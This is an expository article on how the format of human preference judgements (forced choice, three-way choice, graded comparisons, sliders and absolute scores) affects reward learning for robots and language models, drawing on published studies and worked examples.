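# Degree-of-preference inputs: how the format of a human judgement affects what robots and language models learn

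## What a preference question asks and how the answer is recorded

Learning from human preferences is a family of methods for training robots and language models when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. People judge which samples of a system's behaviour are better, and engineers train the system towards the behaviour these people favour. The people giving judgements are called annotators, or participants when they take part in a study. In some question formats, annotators only name the better of two behaviours. In others, they also say how much better it is, using a worded grade, a slider or a price. These are called degree-of-preference inputs. Designers have to choose a format before they collect any answers, and the choice affects both how well people answer and what a system can learn from them.

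### One question in five formats

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) tested a slider with a robot arm that serves drinks. The arm can bring milk, orange juice or water, and carry the glass around or over a stove. The route over the stove may warm the drink, and the arm may hit a pan handle on the way.

Suppose an annotator watches two videos of this arm, each showing a trajectory, which is one recorded run of the robot's behaviour. In video A, the arm carries orange juice around the stove. In video B, it carries the juice over the stove and passes rather close to the pan. The annotator likes A somewhat better, and the five common formats record that opinion in quite different ways.

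| Format | What the annotator can answer | This annotator's answer | A typical record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A or B | A | 1 (B would be 0) |
| Three-way choice | A, B or "about equal" | A | 1 (a tie would be 0.5) |
| Graded comparison | A or B, each "slightly", "clearly" or "much" better | A is slightly better | +1 on a scale from −3 to +3 |
| Slider comparison | Any position on a bar between A and B | About a third of the way towards A | 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1 |
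| Absolute scores | A number for each video on its own | A gets 7, B gets 5 | 7 and 5 out of 10 |

The forced choice records only which video the annotator preferred, so the record would have been the same if the arm in video B had knocked the pan to the floor. With three options, a slightly less exacting annotator might have chosen "about equal"; how to model that answer is a separate topic. The three-way choice is a special case of the slider. Wilde and colleagues describe their slider by its step size, and a step of 1 on a scale from −1 to 1 leaves three positions.

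Only absolute scores let the annotator report that both runs were bad, which matters when bad runs hurt the user. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes a walking exoskeleton whose wearer compares each gait with the previous one and also labels it with an ordered category such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". The comparisons give finer detail about which gaits the wearer likes, while the labels identify gaits the exoskeleton should avoid, which a comparison between two unpleasant gaits can't do.

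Names for the formats vary between papers. Wilde and colleagues call the forced choice "strict choice", the three-way choice "soft choice" and the slider comparison "scale feedback". Bıyık's thesis uses "weak" instead of "soft" for the three-way comparison.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and sorted human feedback along nine dimensions. The five formats match on several of these, since in each the annotator deliberately evaluates behaviour they have seen instead of demonstrating it. They differ in whether the judgement is relative to another behaviour or absolute, and in whether the set of choices is binary, discrete or infinite. A forced choice is relative and binary. Three-way and graded comparisons are relative and discrete, a slider comparison is relative and close to infinite, and a score out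 of ten is absolute and discrete. The survey's formula for relative feedback allows only "better", "worse" and "equal", which probably reflects how the field has used comparisons, but a comparison with a degree attached does not quite fit it.

### From answers to a reward model

A robot in training produces far more behaviour than anyone could watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore asked people about less than 1% of it. They used the answers to train a reward model, a function that gives any behaviour a number for how good it is. Three processes ran at the same time. The simulated robot acted and learned to collect more predicted reward. The software picked pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and sent them to a person to compare. An optimiser kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

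The optimiser needs a rule that links rewards to answers, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two trajectories, and P(A over B) is the chance that an annotator picks A. Equal rewards give 50%. A reward difference of 1 gives about 73%, 2 gives about 88%, and 3 gives about 95%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins. Because the formula uses only the difference, adding 10 to every reward would change no prediction. Comparisons alone therefore cannot place a trajectory on an absolute scale, which is the exoskeleton problem in mathematical form.

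Fitting the model means finding rewards that make the recorded answers likely. For each pair, the optimiser computes a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, −[m log P + (1 − m) log(1 − P)], where P is the predicted chance of A and m records the answer as 1 for A, 0 for B or 0.5 for a tie. The loss for a single pair is lowest when P equals m, so a tie pulls the two rewards together. A win pushes them apart, in principle without limit, because P reaches 0 or 1 only when the difference between the rewards is infinite.

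In practice, contradictory answers and a penalty on large network weights limit how large the rewards grow. Christiano and colleagues added another limit by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better. Under that assumption, the predicted chance can never exceed 95%, and a reward difference of 1 predicts about 71% instead of 73%.

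The same method can handle answers that give a degree of preference. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaced the fixed values 0, 0.5 and 1 with any value between 0 and 1, which the annotator chose to show how much better one clip was. If an annotator enters 0.8, the loss is lowest at P = 0.8, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.4. Wilde and colleagues instead treated the slider position as a fraction of the largest reward difference the annotator could encounter.

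A reward model can be trained on absolute scores without the Bradley-Terry model. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on simulated scores from 1 to 10 by minimizing the squared difference between each score and the predicted total reward. They trained another on comparisons with the cross-entropy loss.

The 73% can describe one annotator or a whole population. In the first reading, an annotator shown the same pair many times picks A about 73 times in 100. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses the second, in which 73% of the population prefers A and each recorded answer is a random draw from that population. The formula is the same for both, and one answer per pair is not enough to distinguish an annotator who wavers from a population that is divided.

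### Reliability, consistency and calibration

A good format should produce answers with three properties, each of which has a simple test.

- **Reliability** is whether the same annotator, or another one, gives the same answer to the same question. Test: show the pair again and count the matches.
- **Consistency** is whether answers to different questions, or in different formats, fit one ordering. Test: find an annotator who picked A over B and B over C, and see whether they pick A over C.
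- **Calibration** is whether the stated degree corresponds to something real, such as a gap in value or a probability that people repeat the choice. Test: check whether pairs marked "much better" have larger gaps, or more repeatable winners, than pairs marked "slightly better".

Metz, Lindner and colleagues call the first property "precision", one of their seven qualities of good feedback, and recommend measuring it with the same repeated questions. They also expect people to answer more precisely when they have fewer options to choose from, because the options are easier to tell apart.

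An annotator who always drags the slider to the end nearest the better video may be perfectly reliable and consistent, but the slider positions won't show how strongly the annotator prefers that video. The consistency test also works across formats, since a person who picks A in a comparison should give A the higher score when rating the two videos separately.

Calibration is the hardest of the three to check, because the tester needs the real quantity to compare with. In a simulator, engineers can write the true reward function themselves and calculate the difference in reward between two runs. No such number exists for a person's taste in how a robot arm should carry orange juice. Testers can only count how often people repeat their choice, which measures how sure they are and may not match how much they care.

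### How much better, or how sure?

A "degree of preference" can mean how much better A is than B, or how sure the annotator is that A is better. The two often increase together because larger differences are usually easier to see.

An annotator's certainty can differ from the strength of their preference, as when a flaw is obvious but trivial. Suppose two runs of the drink-serving arm are identical except that in one of them a drop of water lands on the counter. The drop is easy to see but matters little, so the annotator is certain that the other run is slightly better. In another pair, one arm passes right by the handle of a pan of hot oil, and the camera angle hides whether it touched the handle. Tipping the pan would be a disaster, but the arm may have had plenty of room and simply taken the quicker route. The annotator is unsure whether there was a flaw at all, though it would be a serious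 one.

A reward model trained on plain choices ranks the severity of these two mistakes in the wrong order. If 99 of 100 annotators pick the run without the drop, and 60 of 100 pick the run that avoids the pan, the Bradley-Terry formula gives reward differences of 4.6 and 0.4. The fitted model therefore penalises the drop of water about eleven times as much as the near miss, and a robot that maximised these rewards would reach past the hot oil to keep the counter dry.

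Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, put the difficulty into a formula in their work on language models. They divide the reward difference by a noise level q, which may vary from one question to the next:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)/q))

If the rewards and q all double, every probability stays the same, so we can learn from choices only the ratio of the reward difference to the noise. The drop of water could have a reward difference of 1 with noise of 0.22, and the near miss a difference of 10 with noise of 25, and the choices would look the same as above. More choices of the same kind would only make our estimate of that ratio more precise.

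Asking for a degree of preference could supply the missing information, provided the question is about the size of the difference. Researchers have asked about both size and confidence. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision*, the number stood for how much better one clip was. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers compared summaries written by a language model and used a 9-point scale to record how confident they were that one was better. The two kinds of number look alike in a database, and the cross-entropy loss treats an entry of 0.8 as an 80% chance of choosing A, whatever the annotator meant. A slider that only asks how strongly someone prefers A doesn't specify whether to rate size or confidence, so one person may put the drop of water near the middle because the difference is small, and another may put it at the far end because they are sure of their choice.

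A slider's middle position can mean either that two clips are equally good or that the annotator can't tell which is better. Christiano and colleagues separated these meanings by giving annotators one button for "tie" and another for "can't tell". Under their written instructions for a simulated pendulum, the right answer was a tie if the pendulum had fallen over in both clips, and often "can't tell" if it was off the side of the screen. The system stored a tie as 0.5 and discarded the "can't tell" answers.

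Annotators can be asked directly, in a second question, how certain they are. Metz, Lindner and colleagues treat this uncertainty as something to measure separately, for instance with a confidence slider, but the extra question makes every judgement slower and more tiring.

### Why comparisons became the default

Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, a post from the researcher Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, makes an early argument for comparisons from the experience of rating. It is hard to score an action between 0 and 1 without knowing what else the system could have done. Scores must also be sensitive enough for the system to benefit from small improvements, yet consistent across thousands of separate judgements, and these demands conflict. A comparison avoids most of these problems by showing the annotator the alternative. The post allows for a degree of preference, from −1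 to 1, but argues that the sign alone would be enough for most purposes.

The 2017 experiments put the argument into practice, and their results made comparisons seem quick to collect and sufficient for training. Contractors read one or two sentences about a task and then chose the clip "in which better things happen", in the words of their instructions. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. With 700 answers per task, simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 answers, given in under an hour.

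Christiano and colleagues said they chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently, especially for robot movement. They reported this from experience and gave no figures. They also tested both formats as training data, but a program with access to the true reward supplied the answers. On the simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores, probably because reward sizes varied so much that scores were hard to predict. On Atari video games, where they had clipped the rewards to a narrow range, neither format won consistently. The test measured how well a network learns from perfect answers, so it does not show how well people give them. Eight years later, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues still wrote that comparisons are popular because researchers *assume* they are easier for people.

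The default format does not record how strongly someone prefers one option to another. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that must choose between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually goes well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. To choose, the system needs to know how much better or worse the three outcomes are than each other, as well as their order. Knowing the strength of preferences can also make some questions unnecessary. If someone strongly prefers A to C and only slightly prefers A to B, then they probably prefer B to C. Kaufmann and colleagues chose not to ask annotators for strength directly, because it would add work and because people have trouble judging their own preferences that finely. They instead looked for signs of strength in information that annotators provide anyway, such as how quickly they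 answer.

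## How much information each answer format can carry, and when noise cancels it

An answer chosen from k options carries at most log₂ k bits of information, and it reaches that limit when all the options are equally likely. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. A forced choice therefore carries at most 1 bit, a three-way choice 1.58 and a graded comparison with five options 2.32. A slider that runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 has 21 positions and can carry up to 4.39 bits, so in theory one slider answer could replace more than four forced choices.

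Real answers carry less than the maximum, partly because people use some options more than others. If annotators in a three-way choice pick each video 45% of the time and "about equal" 10% of the time, the average answer carries 1.37 bits, compared with 1.58 if all three options were equally common. In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) found that large differences were rarer than small ones in basketball scores, film ratings and GPT-4's ratings of chatbot answers. This suggests that the outer positions of a slider may often go unused.

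Noise reduces the information further. An annotator who picks the better of two videos 80% of the time conveys only 0.28 bits per forced choice. If an annotator using the 21-position slider is equally likely to land on the intended position, the one to its left or the one to its right, each answer carries a little under 3 bits, about as many as a perfectly steady annotator would convey on a seven-point scale.

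### What a degree adds if the noise stays the same

Bits count distinguishable answers, but a designer usually wants to know how precisely an answer lets them estimate quality, which statisticians measure with Fisher information. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (Hu, Ahn and Jasin, 2026) sets the scale so that reading one customer's opinion directly, without a rating scale, counts as 1. Any rating counts for less, and it provides the most information when an item's quality is near the boundary between two options, because a small change in quality then moves many people from one option to the other.

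Hu and colleagues applied the measure to data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. For the task of picking the ten best of 200 films, a five-star answer scored 0.78 and a like/dislike answer 0.45. One five-star answer was therefore worth about 1.7 like/dislike answers, well below the 2.3 expected from the bit count. Both scores depend on where the boundaries between ratings lie. Most people liked all the films in contention for the top ten, so a "like" did little to separate them.

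A finer scale can also discourage people from answering. Hu and colleagues cite a test in which Netflix got about three times as many ratings with thumbs up and down as with five stars, which more than cancels the finer scale's 1.7-fold advantage. By their calculation, five stars are worth using only if they reduce the number of completed questionnaires by less than about 40%.

The same formula works for comparisons. Suppose an annotator forms a noisy impression of how much better A is than B. A slider records the whole impression, while a forced choice records only whether it favours A or B. The table shows how much information a forced choice gives about the size of the gap.

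| True gap in A's favour, in standard deviations of the noise | Chance that the annotator picks A | Information in a forced choice (slider = 1) | How much noisier the slider can be before it loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 1.25 times |
| 1 | 84% | 0.44 | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 98% | 0.13 | 2.8 times |

When two options are close, a forced choice keeps nearly two-thirds of the information a slider would give, so a slider that makes people's answers 25% noisier loses its advantage. When option A is clearly better, nearly everyone picks it, so one more vote for A adds little information about how much better it is. Asking for a degree of preference therefore adds the most information when the winner is obvious.

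### When comparisons beat scores

The table assumes that people are equally noisy in every format unless we say otherwise. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested that assumption for forced choices and absolute scores. The data processing inequality, a theorem that says processing data never adds information, implies that two scores contain at least as much information as a comparison made by checking which is higher. The same holds for comparisons that people make directly only if comparisons made from scores are just as accurate.

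Shah and colleagues recruited 100 workers for each of seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They randomly gave each worker either the scoring or the comparison version, then converted the scores into comparisons and counted the errors. The figures below come from the successor paper by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*.

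| Task | Errors, direct comparisons | Errors, scores turned into comparisons | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
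| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% (disagreement) | 42% (disagreement) | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 31% (disagreement) | 35% (disagreement) | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons did better on six of the seven tasks. Their lead was largest on circles and piano notes, where people can easily tell which circle is larger or which note is higher without being able to put a number on either. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare items by first scoring each one in their heads.

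Preferences between robot behaviours are probably more like the last two tasks. Those have no right answer, so their figures measure how often workers disagreed with each other, and the differences are small and in opposite directions. The sizes of the other gaps are also somewhat uncertain, since the error for scored distances is 46% in the 2014 paper but 20% in the 2015 paper. The times are for a whole task, and the two versions may not have asked for the same number of answers, so we can't work out from them how long one answer takes.

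Lower noise does not settle the matter, because a score can still carry more detail than a forced choice. To weigh one against the other, Shah and colleagues write each format as the true quality plus random noise from a bell curve:

- Score for A = wA + noise, with variance σc²
- Forced choice = the sign of (wA − wB + noise), with variance σ²
- Graded difference = wA − wB + noise

Here wA and wB are the true qualities. The second line is the Thurstone model, which is similar to Bradley-Terry but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. The third line is the closest match to a slider comparison, which none of the seven tasks used.

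Suppose people give n answers, spread evenly over d behaviours. With scores, each behaviour gets n/d answers, and the average squared error per behaviour is σc² × d/n. With forced choices, if n is large enough, the error lies between bℓ × σ² × d/n and bu × σ² × d/n, where bℓ and bu depend on how widely the behaviours differ relative to the noise, but not on n or d. Doubling the number of answers would halve the error in both formats, so the noise levels decide which is better. Forced choices are better if bu × σ² is smaller than σc², and scores are better if bℓ × σ² is larger than σc².

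The theory doesn't establish which format is better between these two conditions, and the gap between them is wide. With the constants in the 2014 paper, bu is never below 80, so the theorem guarantees that forced choices are better only if the noise in scores has about nine times the standard deviation of the noise in comparisons. For a real project, the accompanying advice to try both formats on a few questions with known answers and measure the noise is more useful.

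Shah and colleagues also compared the formats after pooling workers' answers. They drew five workers at random for each format, estimated the true values from their answers, and repeated this 100 times. For city distances, the average squared error was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.44 with comparisons and 0.51 with scores. For spelling mistakes, where workers had been almost equally noisy in both formats, it was 0.36 with comparisons and 0.35 with scores. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

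The theory does give graded differences one clear advantage over forced choices. The worst-case error from forced choices grows without limit as behaviours spread further apart, because nearly everyone picks the same winner and the votes no longer show how big the gap is. The corresponding bound for graded differences has no term that grows with the spread. This is the same case as the bottom row of the earlier table, and it too depends on people being able to report large gaps about as precisely as small ones.

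### Generous and strict annotators

Random noise averages out as answers accumulate, but differences in how people use a scale may not. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, describe a lenient reviewer whose scores all fall between 0.6 and 1, and a strict one who never scores above 0.4.

Such a pair can easily reverse the order of two behaviours. Suppose the drink-serving arm deserves 6 out of 10 for carrying juice around the stove (A) and 5 for carrying it over the stove (B). A generous annotator adds 2 points to every score, and a strict one subtracts 2.

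| | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Generous annotator | 8 | 7 |
| Strict annotator | 4 | 3 |

Both annotators prefer A by one point, and if both score both videos, the average scores also favor A by one point. But in a large project, each annotator sees only a fraction of the videos. If the generous annotator scores only B and the strict one scores only A, the dataset contains a 7 for B and a 4 for A, and a reward model trained on it learns that reaching over the stove is better by three points.

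Simpler ratings have the same problem, since one person's thumbs-up may not mean the same as another's (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026, *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*). In *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025) analysed the case where annotators all agree on the order and never make mistakes, but each has their own unknown threshold for a "like". One person's ratings can separate two behaviours only if that person's threshold falls between them. The number of annotators needed for a nearly perfect ranking of n behaviours then grows like n², while the number of comparisons needed grows only like n log n. For 100 behaviours, ignoring constants, that means 10,000 annotators against about 660 comparisons. A five-level scale would reduce the 10,000 to about 2,500. Far fewer annotators are needed if it's enough to place each behaviour within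 a few ranks of its true position.

A degree-of-preference input removes the offset, because the same person judges both behaviours. The generous annotator's difference is 8 − 7 = 1 and the strict annotator's is 4 − 3 = 1, so both would put a slider in the same place. The input also loses the overall level, which is why some researchers combine formats, as with the walking exoskeleton. Goldberger and Rudi propose using ratings early to find the promising items and comparisons later to order them. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality. In their simulations, using ratings and comparisons together beat either format alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the software concentrated the comparisons on those items. But their model uses the same neutral point for every annotator,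 so it doesn't correct for differences in generosity.

### Annotators who favour the ends of the scale

People also differ in how much of the scale they use. In a common model, a person's score is a × quality + b, where a is the stretch and b is the offset. When the same person judges A and B, subtracting one score from the other removes the offset but not the stretch, leaving a × (wA − wB).

Suppose three people compare the two videos on a slider from −1 to 1, with positive numbers favouring A. Two prefer A but move the slider cautiously, stopping at 0.2. The third prefers B no more strongly than the others prefer A, but tends to use the full range and drags the slider to −0.8. The average is −0.13, so B wins, although A would have won a forced choice two to one.

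The same thing happens when a reward model is trained on these answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, they become 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. With the cross-entropy loss, the predicted chance of A settles at their average, 0.43, so B again ranks higher. If the model starts by predicting 50%, each answer moves the rewards in proportion to its distance from 0.5, so the emphatic annotator's answer moves them four times as far as either cautious one. With forced choices, all three answers would move the rewards by the same amount.

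One remedy is to divide each person's answers by how far they typically move the slider. This needs a fair number of answers from everyone, and it would also erase real differences if some people simply care more. Wang and Shah describe a related problem in peer review. They quote John Langford, programme chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". One reason may be that reviewers stretch different parts of the scale by different amounts. In another of Wang and Shah's examples, one reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 mean the same as a second reviewer's 0.1 and 0.9, and the two might agree closely elsewhere on the scale.

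Forced choices avoid offset and stretch by recording neither. But Wang and Shah prove that scores can carry useful information beyond the ranking, contrary to what many researchers have concluded. They assume only that each reviewer gives better items higher scores. Two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. A rule with some randomness can beat a coin toss at picking the better item in every possible case, but no deterministic rule can. The randomized rule picks the higher-scoring item with probability (1 + g/(1 + g))/2, where g is the gap between the two scores, so a larger gap makes that choice more likely.

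The drink example shows why this works. If the generous annotator gets B, the scores are 7 for B and 4 for A, and the rule picks B 87.5% of the time. If the generous annotator gets A, the scores are 8 for A and 3 for B, and the rule picks A about 92% of the time. The gap is wider when the generous annotator gets A, the better video, so over both assignments the rule is right 52% of the time, compared with exactly half the time for always picking the higher score.

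A gain of two percentage points is small, but the proof shows that scores contain information that rankings lack. Wang and Shah extend the result to rankings of many items, where each reviewer scores a pair. According to Fageot and colleagues, most published findings favour comparisons over ratings, and this result is the only exception they know of. The proof also requires each reviewer's scores to match that reviewer's own ranking. Wang and Shah were thinking of careful work such as peer review, and they warn that the match may fail in quick crowdsourced tasks. Christiano and colleagues' contractors answered within seconds, so their work was much closer to those quick tasks.

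### What the models assume about stated strength

Xu and colleagues prove that when a ranking comes from simply adding up the answers, and there are enough of them, discarding the grades makes the ranking more accurate. Their formulas imply that, with four grades in each direction, graded answers on close pairs require 22% to 28% more data to match the accuracy of the same answers without grades.

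This result follows from the model's assumption that the true gap between two items affects only which one the annotator prefers. The grade comes from the same distribution whether the items are nearly equal or far apart, so it is noise. A "much better" still counts for several times as much as a "slightly better" in the total, although it carries no more information.

Xu and colleagues also tested the idea on MovieLens. Counting how many people preferred each film predicted other users' preferences better than adding up the differences in stars. But users in that dataset hadn't stated how much they preferred one film to another, so the researchers calculated this by subtracting one star rating from the other. The test also scored only the direction of each held-out preference, which suits a method that counts directions.

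Shah and colleagues' model of graded differences assumes the opposite, that the reported strength equals the true gap on average and is equally noisy for every pair. Under that assumption, a degree helps unless asking for it adds noise. Real annotators could be anywhere between the two models, and Wilde and colleagues' slider model for their robot makes assumptions that differ from both.

All these models treat errors as independent, which is doubtful for robot videos. If the camera angle hides whether the arm touched the pan handle, everyone who watches that video may make the same mistake, and more answers will only make the mistake look more certain. The models' bell curve also ignores the ends of the slider. Someone who has already dragged it all the way towards A can't report that the next pair is even more lopsided, and lopsided pairs are where a degree should help most. The models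 also assume that an annotator's hundredth answer is as noisy as the first.

To choose between the formats, we would need to know whether people use "much better" for larger gaps than "slightly better", and how much noisier their answers become when they are asked for a degree. The added noise matters most for close pairs, where 25% more noise would be enough to cancel the benefit of asking for a degree.

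## Robot experiments: a slider against a three-way choice

The experiment with the drink-serving robot gives the most direct evidence on whether a degree of preference is worth the extra noise. Wilde and colleagues taught the robot people's tastes from slider comparisons and from three-way choices. Models trained on slider answers predicted people's later answers much better than models trained on three-way choices. But people liked the robot's behaviour about equally with either format, and they found the three-way choice easier to use.

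### From a slider position to a reward

The robot describes each trajectory by a short list of features. The drink-serving arm has eight: its speed, its maximum height, a yes-or-no entry for each of the three drinks, the orientation of the pan, whether the arm passes over the pan or behind it, and whether it hits the pan. A trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of its features:

r = w1 × f1 + w2 × f2 + …

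The robot knows the features f but has to learn the weights w, which measure how much a particular user cares about each feature. Once it has estimated the weights, it performs the trajectory with the highest estimated reward. Christiano and colleagues needed hundreds of comparisons to train a neural network as a reward model, but a robot with only eight weights to learn can learn a lot from ten or twenty answers.

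The model assumes that a user moves the slider in proportion to the reward difference, up to a saturation point beyond which they go straight to the end of the bar (−1 for B, 1 for A):

slider = (rA − rB) / (saturation × largest gap), cut off at −1 and 1

The largest gap is the difference in reward, under that user's own weights, between the best and worst trajectories. Saturation is the fraction of this gap at which the user moves the slider to the end of the bar.

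Suppose there are only two features, and video A scores 0.6 higher than B on the first and 0.2 lower on the second. For a user who gives both features a weight of 1, the reward difference is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If their largest reward difference is 1 and their saturation is 0.8, they reach the end of the slider at a difference of 0.8, so a difference of 0.4 puts the slider at 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Someone with the same weights and a saturation of 1 would stop at 0.4. With a saturation of 0.25, they would drag the slider all the way to A.

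The saturation parameter therefore partly corrects for annotators who stretch the scale differently. The robot learns each user's saturation along with their weights, which it can do because it learns from one person's answers at a time. The correction works only if the user's saturation stays the same throughout the session and the user moves the slider twice as far for a difference twice as large.

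### What one answer rules out

If the user in the example simply picks A, the robot learns that rA is at least as large as rB:

0.6 × w1 − 0.2 × w2 ≥ 0

So w2 is at most three times w1. If we plot every possible pair of weights as a point, the answer rules out all the points on one side of a straight line through the origin. The remaining region is called a half-space, and it has the same form with eight or more weights.

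A slider answer of 0.5 is much more specific. If the robot knew that this user reaches the end of the bar at a difference of 0.8, it could write

0.6 × w1 − 0.2 × w2 = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

The solutions to this equation form a line that includes the true weights (1, 1). With more features, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. An answer at the end of the bar is less informative, because it only shows that the difference is at least 0.8. That again leaves a half-space, though a smaller one than the forced choice leaves.

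In practice the robot doesn't know the 0.8, so one slider answer can't pin the weights to that line. A second answer can remove the unknown. Suppose the next pair has a feature difference of (0.2, 0.4). The reward difference is now 0.6, and the same user puts the slider at 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Whatever the saturation point is, the second reward difference must be 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times the first:

0.2 × w1 + 0.4 × w2 = 1.5 × (0.6 × w1 − 0.2 × w2)

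The solution is w1 = w2, so two noiseless slider answers show that the user cares equally about the two features. That is enough for the robot to pick the best trajectory, because doubling both weights would not change which one is best. Two forced choices on the same pairs would have left a wide range of possible users, from one who cares three times as much about the second feature as about the first to one who mildly dislikes the second feature.

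Wilde and colleagues turn this advantage into a general guarantee. They define the worst-case error as the error of the worst estimate among all the weights compatible with a user's answers. If the questions are the same and there is no noise, this error is never larger with a slider than with forced choices. Any weights that make the reward difference equal to some positive number also make it greater than zero, so weights that fit the slider answers also fit the corresponding choices. The weights compatible with the slider answers are therefore a subset of those compatible with the choices, so their worst-case error can't be larger.

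The guarantee doesn't quantify how much smaller the error is, and it compares the slider with a forced choice rather than a three-way choice. It also assumes no noise, whereas the doubt about sliders has always been whether people can use them precisely enough.

### Adding noise and steps

To represent real people, the model adds random noise from a bell curve to the slider position and rounds it to the nearest step on the bar. With this noise, the robot can no longer rule out weights completely, but each answer makes some weights more probable and others less so. The robot's final estimate is the average of all possible weights, each counted according to its probability.

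The size of the noise makes a large difference. In the example, the user means to put the slider at 0.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, it moves the slider by 0.1 or less about two-thirds of the time, and the slider practically never ends up on B's side. With a standard deviation of 0.35, the slider ends up on B's side about 6% of the time.

Wilde and colleagues used the same formula for the three-way choice, with a step of 1, which makes the two formats easier to compare. But rounding to the nearest position turns everything between −0.5 and 0.5 into "about equal". The user in the example is exactly on the boundary, so the model gives them a 50% chance of answering "about equal", even though the reward difference between the videos is 40% of the largest possible difference. A real person with that preference would probably pick A.

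### Simulated drivers

Wilde and colleagues first tested the slider in a driving simulator, where a car shares the road with another vehicle. They described the car's behaviour with ten features, such as speed, smoothness, distance from the other vehicle and final lane. They drew 71 random sets of weights and combined each with four saturation values (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), giving 284 runs per method. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The baseline was the three-way choice, which had done slightly better than the forced choice.

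In each run the robot asked 20 questions about pairs from a set of 200 trajectories. It selected the pairs in one of three ways:

- by information gain, which looks for the pair whose answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty the most;
- by maximum regret, which pairs the best trajectories for two plausible but very different users;
- at random.

The main measure was alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. An alignment of 1 means the robot has learned the exact balance between the features, and random guesses average about 0.

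| Choice of pairs | Three-way, 10 questions | Three-way, 20 questions | Slider, 10 questions | Slider, 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | .67 | .79 | .81 | .90 |
| Maximum regret | .59 | .67 | .71 | .75 |
| Random | .52 | .63 | .67 | .77 |

These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives slightly different ones, with an improvement from .77 to .86 after 20 questions chosen by information gain. That is equivalent to cutting the angular error from about 40 degrees to about 31. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, but the slider is ahead by a similar amount in both versions, and all the differences after 20 questions are statistically significant (p < .001).

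In every row of the table, ten slider answers produced better alignment than twenty three-way answers. The slider therefore at least halved the number of questions needed, which spares people substantial work if each question involves watching two videos. The reduction is smaller than the raw bit counts of 4.39 and 1.58 would suggest.

The robot's behaviour improved less than its alignment. Wilde and colleagues also measured relative reward, which is the reward the user gets from the robot's chosen trajectory as a fraction of the best available. With information gain, relative reward was already .97 with the three-way choice, so the slider could raise it only slightly, to 1.

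A better alignment doesn't guarantee better behaviour, as the slider paper's first author later showed in *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023). In one example, a robot has to trade a short path against a smooth one, and the user cares equally about both, so the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have an alignment of .98. In one scene, the first estimate leads to a relative reward of .98 and the second to only .92. In another scene, with a different goal, the second estimate leads to the best path and the first to a relative reward of .95.

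Wilde and Alonso-Mora then drew random weights for several tasks, including the drink-serving one, and treated them as if a robot had learned them. For the drink-serving task, the correlation between alignment and relative reward averaged only .45. The simulated slider clearly gave the robot a better estimate of what the user cared about, but we can't infer from this that the robot would have served drinks much better.

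The simulations are also circular, because the simulated users moved the slider exactly as the robot's model assumed, with the amount of noise it expected. Real people may not move a slider in proportion to how strongly they prefer an option, so the results show how much a slider can add if the model is right. In further simulations that raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.1 to 0.3, both formats did worse, but the slider stayed ahead on alignment and relative reward.

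### Two studies with people

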